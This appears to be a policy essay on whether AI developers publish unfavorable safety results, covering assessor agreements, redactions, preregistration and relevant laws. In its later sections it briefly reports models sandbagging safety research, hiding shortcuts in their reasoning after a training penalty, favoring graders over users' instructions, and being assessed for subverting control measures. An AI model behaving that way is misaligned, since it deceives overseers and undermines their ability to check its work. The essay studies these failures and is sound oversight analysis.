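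Developers would probably change their behavior once people began to interpret their silence. A developer with a reassuring result would publish it quickly to avoid suspicion. The remaining registered studies without published results would then look even worse, which would give developers a reason to publish moderately bad results too. But they would also have more reason not to register studies that might produce bad results, or to try them informally first.

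A developer that promises to publish by a particular date breaks its word if the results don't appear, whereas one that made no promise can respond to questions about a missing result by saying it never agreed to publish. If the promise worked and the developer published 95% of both kinds of study, only four reassuring studies and one that found harm would be missing. The chance that an unpublished study had found harm would again be 20%, so outsiders would have little reason to infer anything from the missing results.

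### What outside assessors may publish

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors publication rights that resemble parts of a commitment to publish whatever is found. The standard terms had been much stricter a year earlier. Contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything, so an assessor with a result that would damage OpenAI needed its permission to publish. The contracts also classed the output of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI said that it checked publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it had approved several, including reports by METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior.

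On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-person METR team access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions of sensitive material (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic says it keeps some information private because it could help malicious actors or because it is commercially sensitive, like details of computing power and training.

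A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies model behavior) and Goodfire (a company that analyzes what happens inside models). The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays, which do little harm if they have a fixed end. OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, already included time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

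The terms differ between assessors. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks much like contract work. Apollo and Transluce have published more of their conditions.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the report | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports | Transluce has editorial control |
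| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can the assessor disclose that redactions mattered? | Yes, under the terms of METR's November 2026 report | Yes | Yes |
| Must the developer publish its own safety studies? | No | No | No |
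| Must anyone file an analysis plan first? | No | No, but Apollo has named four claims to assess | No |

Apollo's ban on redacting a finding merely because it is unfavorable is the clause most worth copying. It would be hard to enforce on its own, since OpenAI could call an unfavorable number confidential. But Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions, so a suspicious cut would at least attract attention. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the deal.

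Transluce accepted a larger restriction. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment evaluations, using a handful of models, at least one of which is for internal use only. They may not publish results about internal-only models, so if OpenAI decided against releasing a model because it behaved badly, the public would not learn from Transluce what went wrong. An independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, much as the FDA received the results of antidepressant trials that doctors never saw.

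The agreement also has terms that a publication commitment could borrow. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although the company covers computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the oversight committee.

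Transluce and METR both examine work that developers have done themselves, so unpublished internal studies may become public. But the agreements give assessors the right to publish their reports without requiring developers to publish their own studies. If OpenAI ran a test that Transluce never looked at, the terms would not require OpenAI to release the result.

OpenAI's pilots also fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In September he pledged "employee level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but considers the pledge unmet. The word "employee" did little to specify which systems, documents and models the assessors would see, and a promise to publish "everything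 important" would leave as much room for disagreement.

### What readers get after redaction

METR's assessment of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows how much a right to redact can remove. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the assessment ran for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and drew on internal performance data, staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace.

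The terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR reports that it was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Most of the assessment took place before Anthropic announced the embedded team, so it is a poor guide to how "narrow" the redactions of that team's reports will be.

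METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know they are taking much of the argument on trust, which they could not have learned from an ordinary model report. They still can't judge the redacted evidence themselves, and METR admits that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The headline estimate of the acceleration also depends on the analysis. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across METR's analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR disclosed this range. A plan filed in August could have named a main analysis, so that readers would know which number METR had committed to reporting, whatever the outcome.

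Redaction is sometimes lighter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from a pilot exercise examining the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted original and assessed the extent of Anthropic's redactions and the reasons for them. Under a publication commitment, the outside checker could do the same.

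An assessor who reads the private version can also catch softened wording. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

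Anthropic uses thresholds to decide when a risk needs more attention. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was defensible but left out this uncertainty. Readers would have learned more if Anthropic had committed to publishing the estimate with its range.

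Outside review can also expose simpler errors. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to support its claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. It also objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on later evidence that included its own tests. An analysis plan with a rule for missing answers would have prevented the miscount, but not the survey's other weaknesses.

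### Testing claims or looking for evidence

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI comes closest to a plan announced in advance. Six of its staff will spend four months assessing whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them aligned and under control. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims they will examine:

- Training did not give models an incentive for such subversion.
- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
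- Models have not attempted it during internal use at OpenAI.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Apollo published the four claims before starting, so readers can check that its two reports cover all of them. Apollo has also promised to list any questions it could not assess. But the claims do not specify how much evidence would confirm or refute them, so a developer and an assessor could see the results and then disagree about what makes an evaluation "strong".

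The claim about internal use is the easiest to make precise, because one clear attempt at subversion would refute it, but it is much harder to confirm. Suppose Apollo drew 10,000 records at random from ten million internal tasks and found no attempts. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or about 3,000 attempts across all ten million tasks. Apollo could instead search the most suspicious records, which would be more likely to find an attempt but would give no simple upper limit on the rate. A plan could specify both searches and what each would establish.

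Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that checking developers' claims should be the priority. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and a model may do well on an alignment benchmark because training taught it to game the benchmark. An auditor who confirms a company's claim may therefore establish very little.

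Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and finding creative ways to test them. She also wants them to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that readers do not have to trust their judgment. Other developers could then copy safety methods that were described in enough detail, and scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from fast progress, could join the debate over standards. Anyone could judge whether the investigators had done well, which would make it harder for a company to hire friendly ones.

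Nobody can write a detailed analysis plan for an investigation whose questions will change every week. At that stage, a promise to publish the evidence is more useful than a plan. Investigators could preregister a specific test once they had a hypothesis precise enough for evidence to refute. Apollo's claims could be tested this way if Apollo and OpenAI first agreed on which results would count against them.

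Cotra accepts that confidentiality and limited time will keep investigators from publishing everything. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face included an appendix on methods, but not METR's prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader could still interpret the report's findings about as well as the investigators could. Readers of METR's November assessment of Anthropic cannot, because they lack most of the best evidence. Letting an assessor state its conclusions freely is therefore a weak substitute for letting it show why it reached them.

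### Unwelcome findings published without a promise

Developers sometimes publish embarrassing results that nobody required them to release. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty taught the model to be less open, which makes misbehavior harder to notice.

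In 2025, Google DeepMind published a negative result on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features that people may be able to interpret. Its researchers had invested heavily in these tools. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the features helped detect harmful intent in users' requests. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* reported that a simpler method worked better and that the team would give this line of research a lower priority. The result was useful to other laboratories because they were spending money on the same tools.

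OpenAI has also disclosed failures, including that GPT-6 Astra covertly did poor work on safety research. Apollo Research reported from its earlier work with OpenAI that, as reinforcement learning continued, models could increasingly favor what a grader preferred over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership.

These disclosures are good evidence that developers don't suppress everything unwelcome, but they are little evidence of what share developers do suppress. Each company also chose when to disclose its result and how to frame it. Google used its accident to explain why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning, so the finding supported a policy Google already had. The sparse autoencoder result disappointed researchers but did not threaten a product.

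A developer that publishes voluntarily can stop whenever the next result is worse. If Google had registered the training experiment and promised to report it, readers could have credited it for keeping its word, rather than only for this disclosure. The disclosure still has some value, and critics who treat every admission as a scandal give developers a reason to make fewer of them.

### Whether a developer would keep its word

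A developer can easily promise to publish whatever it finds. Keeping that promise becomes harder after the first bad result, when the developer may find reasons to change the promise.

Anthropic changed a more ambitious commitment in February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training if its safety measures failed to keep up with its models' abilities. The new version dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Critics saw the company as abandoning its promise when it became hard to keep. In November 2026, The Next Web reported on a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety that cited the decision in calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

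Anthropic's reasoning is somewhat persuasive for a pause, because a developer that stops alone may lose customers and influence without slowing anyone else. A developer gives up much less by publishing a study, but one that reports its failures may still look worse than a rival that hides them. Developers could reduce this disadvantage by promising jointly to publish their results.

Anthropic announced the change openly, and no policy can bind a company forever. A publication commitment can allow for changes by stating that they apply only to studies registered afterwards. The developer could then withdraw from the scheme, but it would still have to publish the results of every study already under way. Without this rule, it could wait for a bad result and amend the policy before the publication deadline.

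The promise also depends on employees who know when the company has broken it. OpenAI says it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026 for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. It also says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

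The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without seeing the messages and the rules that applied to them. A company can have legitimate reasons to punish employees for handling secrets carelessly, even when the recipient is a trusted assessor. But employees who do not know exactly what they may tell an assessor will tend to say less.

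A publication commitment should therefore give staff written permission to tell the assessor about any safety study, including one that the developer has stopped or failed to register. It should also specify a secure way to do so, which would make disputes about how staff contacted the assessor less likely.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo covers only part of this. Apollo's staff may talk to OpenAI's researchers, but they can publish what they learn from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings. But if a researcher mentioned an abandoned study and Apollo could find no record of it, OpenAI could keep the details out of the report by declining to confirm them. Apollo could then disclose that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

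## Standards and laws that could require registration

None of the main AI standards or laws requires a developer to register its studies or commit to publishing their results. Several standards recommend registration, but a developer can ignore them without penalty. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require the largest developers to report on some of their safety assessments, and lawmakers could add a requirement to register those assessments in advance.

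### Standards that developers can ignore

The STREAM standard for model reports comes closest to requiring a registered plan. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities and has 28 criteria, each worth up to one point. On one criterion, a report earns half a point for describing the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion about risk. For the full point, it must also state whether the developer registered beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party, how it would interpret the results.

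A developer can satisfy this requirement without registering anything, because it only has to state whether it did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* provides a template sentence with the options "was / was not registered", and choosing "was not" still earns the full point. The disclosure is useful to readers, who otherwise have to guess whether there was a registration.

In the standard's model answer, an imaginary developer tells the British and American government institutes in advance which results would raise its risk rating. The rating would rise if at least three of five conditions held, including that the model improves novices' performance by 30 percentage points or more and that testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time. The developer commits to this rule in advance but can still choose the novices' task after seeing results. The 30-point threshold is higher than the 21.6-point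 gain that Active Site's team assumed when it planned its laboratory trial. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a developer can register a threshold that its model is unlikely to reach.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) preregisters its own tests of developers' models. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, staff write, review and approve the experiments and draft the report of results before they start setting up the model. The plan covers the tasks, the scoring, the analysis and the kind of headline claims to expect. It leaves out the final prompts and settings, which staff tune once they have access to the model. Those choices can change a score considerably, so AISI tunes them on different tasks from the ones it uses in the final test.

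AISI adopted this practice mainly to save time. It often has to finish testing shortly before a release, and planning early leaves less to do under pressure and gives senior staff more time to find mistakes. Its post describes internal approval but no public registry, so outsiders cannot compare the plans with the reports. This matters less for AISI than it would for a developer, because AISI is a government body with no product to sell.

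AISI's definition of preregistration has since spread to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of institutes from nine countries and the European Union that includes AISI. The network completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, around the time of a meeting in Seoul (AISI, 2026). Its glossary calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations and defines it in almost the same words as AISI's post. But none of the steps in the guidance requires preregistration, and the definition mentions neither a time-stamp nor an outside party, so a developer could meet it by having one manager approve another's plan.

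The steps do include some safeguards against selective reporting. Evaluators should record every setting they tried and discarded, and label each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test. An auditor could compare these records with a developer's account of its pilots. The guidance also suggests using 70–80% of a benchmark's questions for tuning and saving 20–30% for the final test. A benchmark of 500 questions would leave only 100 to 150 for that test. A model that failed all 100 could still succeed on about 3% of similar questions, so a developer that wants to show that its model lacks an ability needs a larger benchmark.

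The guidance is for outside evaluators who run automated tests. It does not cover human uplift studies, tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results, where developers have a lot of freedom to choose a convenient answer.

Other official guidance focuses more on how evaluators run and report tests than on when they write the plan. The US standards agency, NIST, drafted a voluntary guide to benchmark tests, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026. The network's guidance draws on the draft for three design principles: comparability, realism and cost control. In Canada, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the federal industry department (ISED), lists five minimum disclosures: the purpose of the test, the method, the model's specifications, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. A developer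 could honestly make these disclosures about one test without revealing that it had run others.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and many co-authors want outsiders to examine developers' private records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings, and proposes four levels of assurance. Level 1, the best current practice, would be the baseline for all frontier developers. The most advanced developers would soon move to level 2, where auditors would see more private information and rely less on the company's word. Only level 4 would let auditors rule out serious deception, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

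A developer that declines such an audit loses little today. Brundage and colleagues want governments to change that by requiring audits of the AI systems they buy, with particularly strict rules in areas such as health and defense. A government could ask for registered studies in the same contracts. This wouldn't need a new law, but it would put pressure only on developers that want government business.

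### How many evaluations link to a plan

Reuel and colleagues found no links to registered test plans for the 635 benchmarks they examined, although public records should contain such links if evaluators routinely registered their tests. Their *Evaluation Cards* software combines an archive of test results, catalogs of models, and benchmark descriptions that a language model compiles from papers and online sources. In June 2026 it held 101,955 results for 5,816 models.

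For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the records also lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, usually the maximum answer length or the temperature. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders' records contained an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' contained none.

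Of the model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of these gaps may be errors by the software, which identified benchmarks correctly only 77.4% of the time in a check.

The 0.0% for preregistration correctly describes the database but is weak evidence about what evaluators do. The published field lists for the test archive and the benchmark descriptions have no place for a preregistration, so the software had no obvious source for a link. Reuel and colleagues also deliberately left decisions made before a test to other systems, such as PREP-Eval. (They did preregister their own literature review.)

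Automatic extraction would also miss a plan that a developer had filed privately with a government institute, or a cryptographic fingerprint in an appendix. It could miss a public plan too. For example, Gringras registered a study that used four existing benchmarks, but a benchmark's documentation would not normally mention every later study that used it.

The median benchmark had 10.7% of the desired documentation, or three fields out of 28, but this headline figure has a similar weakness. It mostly reflects the fact that the software had no matching description for two-thirds of the benchmarks (424 of 635). Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for completeness and the rest scored 11%.

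A researcher could measure adoption better by applying STREAM's question to a random sample of model reports. If none of 60 sampled reports mentioned a registered plan, then probably fewer than 5% of all reports do.

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Agreed amendments brought it close to California's law. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce serious risks. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those that do not sign the code must show compliance another way.

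| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main developers covered | Those with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Reports on assessments | A public summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Much the same | A detailed report to the EU's AI Office, and a public summary where necessary |
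| Duty to register a plan | None | None | None |
| Duty to list every study | None | None | None |
| Misleading statements | Banned if they are material and concern catastrophic risk | A similar ban | Fines for misleading answers to the European Commission's requests for information |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

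California's law already requires something like a registered decision rule. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic abilities. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, so a developer can't raise a published threshold after a bad result without disclosing the change. But the framework doesn't have to name the exact test, prompt or grader, so the developer can still choose a test on which the model scores below the threshold.

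The ban on misleading statements could also apply to selective reporting. If a developer ran five tests of a dangerous model and published only the one that missed the danger, California's attorney general could argue that its summary was misleading as a whole. The attorney general would first have to learn about the other four tests. The law also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the developer could say that it considered those four tests flawed.

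A registry would make such a case much easier to bring, because it would show that the developer had planned all five tests and considered them sound before it saw the scores. Even a STREAM report would help a little, because a developer that falsely claimed to have registered its thresholds would be making a specific statement that a prosecutor could check.

The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because it receives more detail. Under the code, developers should include in their reports at least five randomly chosen samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the code also requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The AI Office could encourage developers to treat registration as evidence of that rigor. But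 the office can't use samples from reported tests to learn about tests the developer left out, and most of the report stays private.

All these laws focus on extreme dangers. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A study that found chatbots made people lonelier or put them out of work would fall outside that definition, so the developer could withhold it without breaking the law.

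### How a mandate could work

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams think a preregistration mandate for AI research is viable if publishers and reviewers agree to it. Developers publish their own model reports, so a mandate for developers would probably have to come from lawmakers.

Whoever requires registration would have to decide who keeps the registry. The regulators that already receive safety reports could do it, but in US medicine the National Library of Medicine runs the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, and the FDA enforces the registration law. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body like the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies, with the government approving its standards. A similar body could keep the registry. It could publish each study's subject, registration date and deadline for results, and keep the full plan sealed until a fixed date.

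The most practical coverage rule would let developers cite only registered tests in their required reports. Regulators could easily check compliance because they would already have the citations. Developers would also have to report every later run of a registered test on the same model.

This rule would miss a study that a developer never intends to cite, such as a trial of how its chatbot affects teenagers. The law could therefore also cover every study with more than, say, 50 human participants. For automated tests, the EU's code offers a partial solution by requiring signatories to assess four named risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. If the law also named the risks, a developer that dropped an unwelcome test would still need a registered test of the same risk, whereas a developer allowed to choose the risks could stop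 testing for that risk altogether.

Registration would have to come before the first scored run of an automated test, or before the first participant starts in a human study. American drug law allows registration up to 21 days after a trial starts, which is harmless when the trial lasts years, but most automated tests would be over by then.

Fines alone would be a weak penalty. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and the FDA's experience suggests that officials may never impose it. Regulators could instead disregard unregistered tests. If a developer's framework requires expensive safeguards unless tests rule out a dangerous ability, a developer with only an unregistered test would have to add the safeguards or run a registered test. Either would take time before a launch, and the developer may care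 more about that delay than about a $1 million fine.

### Cost, speed and secrecy

Registration would add work. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams acknowledge evidence that it can make projects longer and more stressful, although researchers who have tried it generally recommend it. A large developer should be able to manage the paperwork. Suppose a company relies on 30 tests, takes 20 hours to write each plan and releases six models a year. If it needs an hour to update each plan for every later release, the total is 750 hours in the first year, less than half of one employee's time. The work would be harder for a university group or a small company to manage, which is a reason to keep the revenue threshold in the American laws.

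Developers could object that they have only days between finishing a model and releasing it. AISI faces the same deadlines and responds by planning earlier, so registering routine tests might speed up the final weeks. Registration would be more disruptive when testers discover a new problem the day before a launch. The law could let them file a short plan and start immediately, since time-stamping it takes only moments. It should also let a developer act on an alarming unregistered result without waiting to confirm it.

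Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because California already lets developers redact them from published documents. Developers must describe the redactions and keep the full versions for five years. A registry could follow the same rule and use a digital fingerprint to prove that nobody had changed the full plan. Rivals might still learn something from the number and timing of a developer's registrations. The registry could hide this by publishing new entries in monthly batches, provided it recorded the exact time of each one.

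The objection with the most evidence behind it is that registration can become box-ticking. In economics, registrations without full plans have been ineffective, and in psychology, researchers have departed from their plans without disclosing it. ISED also warns that rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming. A developer's lawyers could write plans that filled in every required field but left the important choices open.

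Spot checks would discourage developers from switching outcomes after registration. Suppose a developer registers 100 studies in a year and switches the main outcome in ten of them. An assessor who compared 20 randomly chosen plans with their reports would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one switch. The COMPare team needed one to seven hours per trial for such checks in medicine, so 20 checks would take 20 to 140 hours at that rate. The assessor could also reject vague plans before a study began, while the developer could still fix them.

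A mandate could also discourage research. If a company must register and report a study of its users' mental health, its lawyers may advise against starting one. Medical regulators limit this problem by requiring evidence before they approve a drug, but no American AI law requires developers to study loneliness before releasing a model. Lawmakers could require developers to give qualified outside researchers access to usage data, so that those researchers could study questions the company declines to study.

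Lawmakers who doubt that the benefits justify a broad mandate could start by requiring registration only for human uplift studies. Developers run few of them, recruitment leaves records that are hard to hide, and researchers have to write a protocol anyway. After two years, an assessor could count the registered studies whose main outcome had been published, and lawmakers could use that figure to decide whether to extend the requirement to automated tests.
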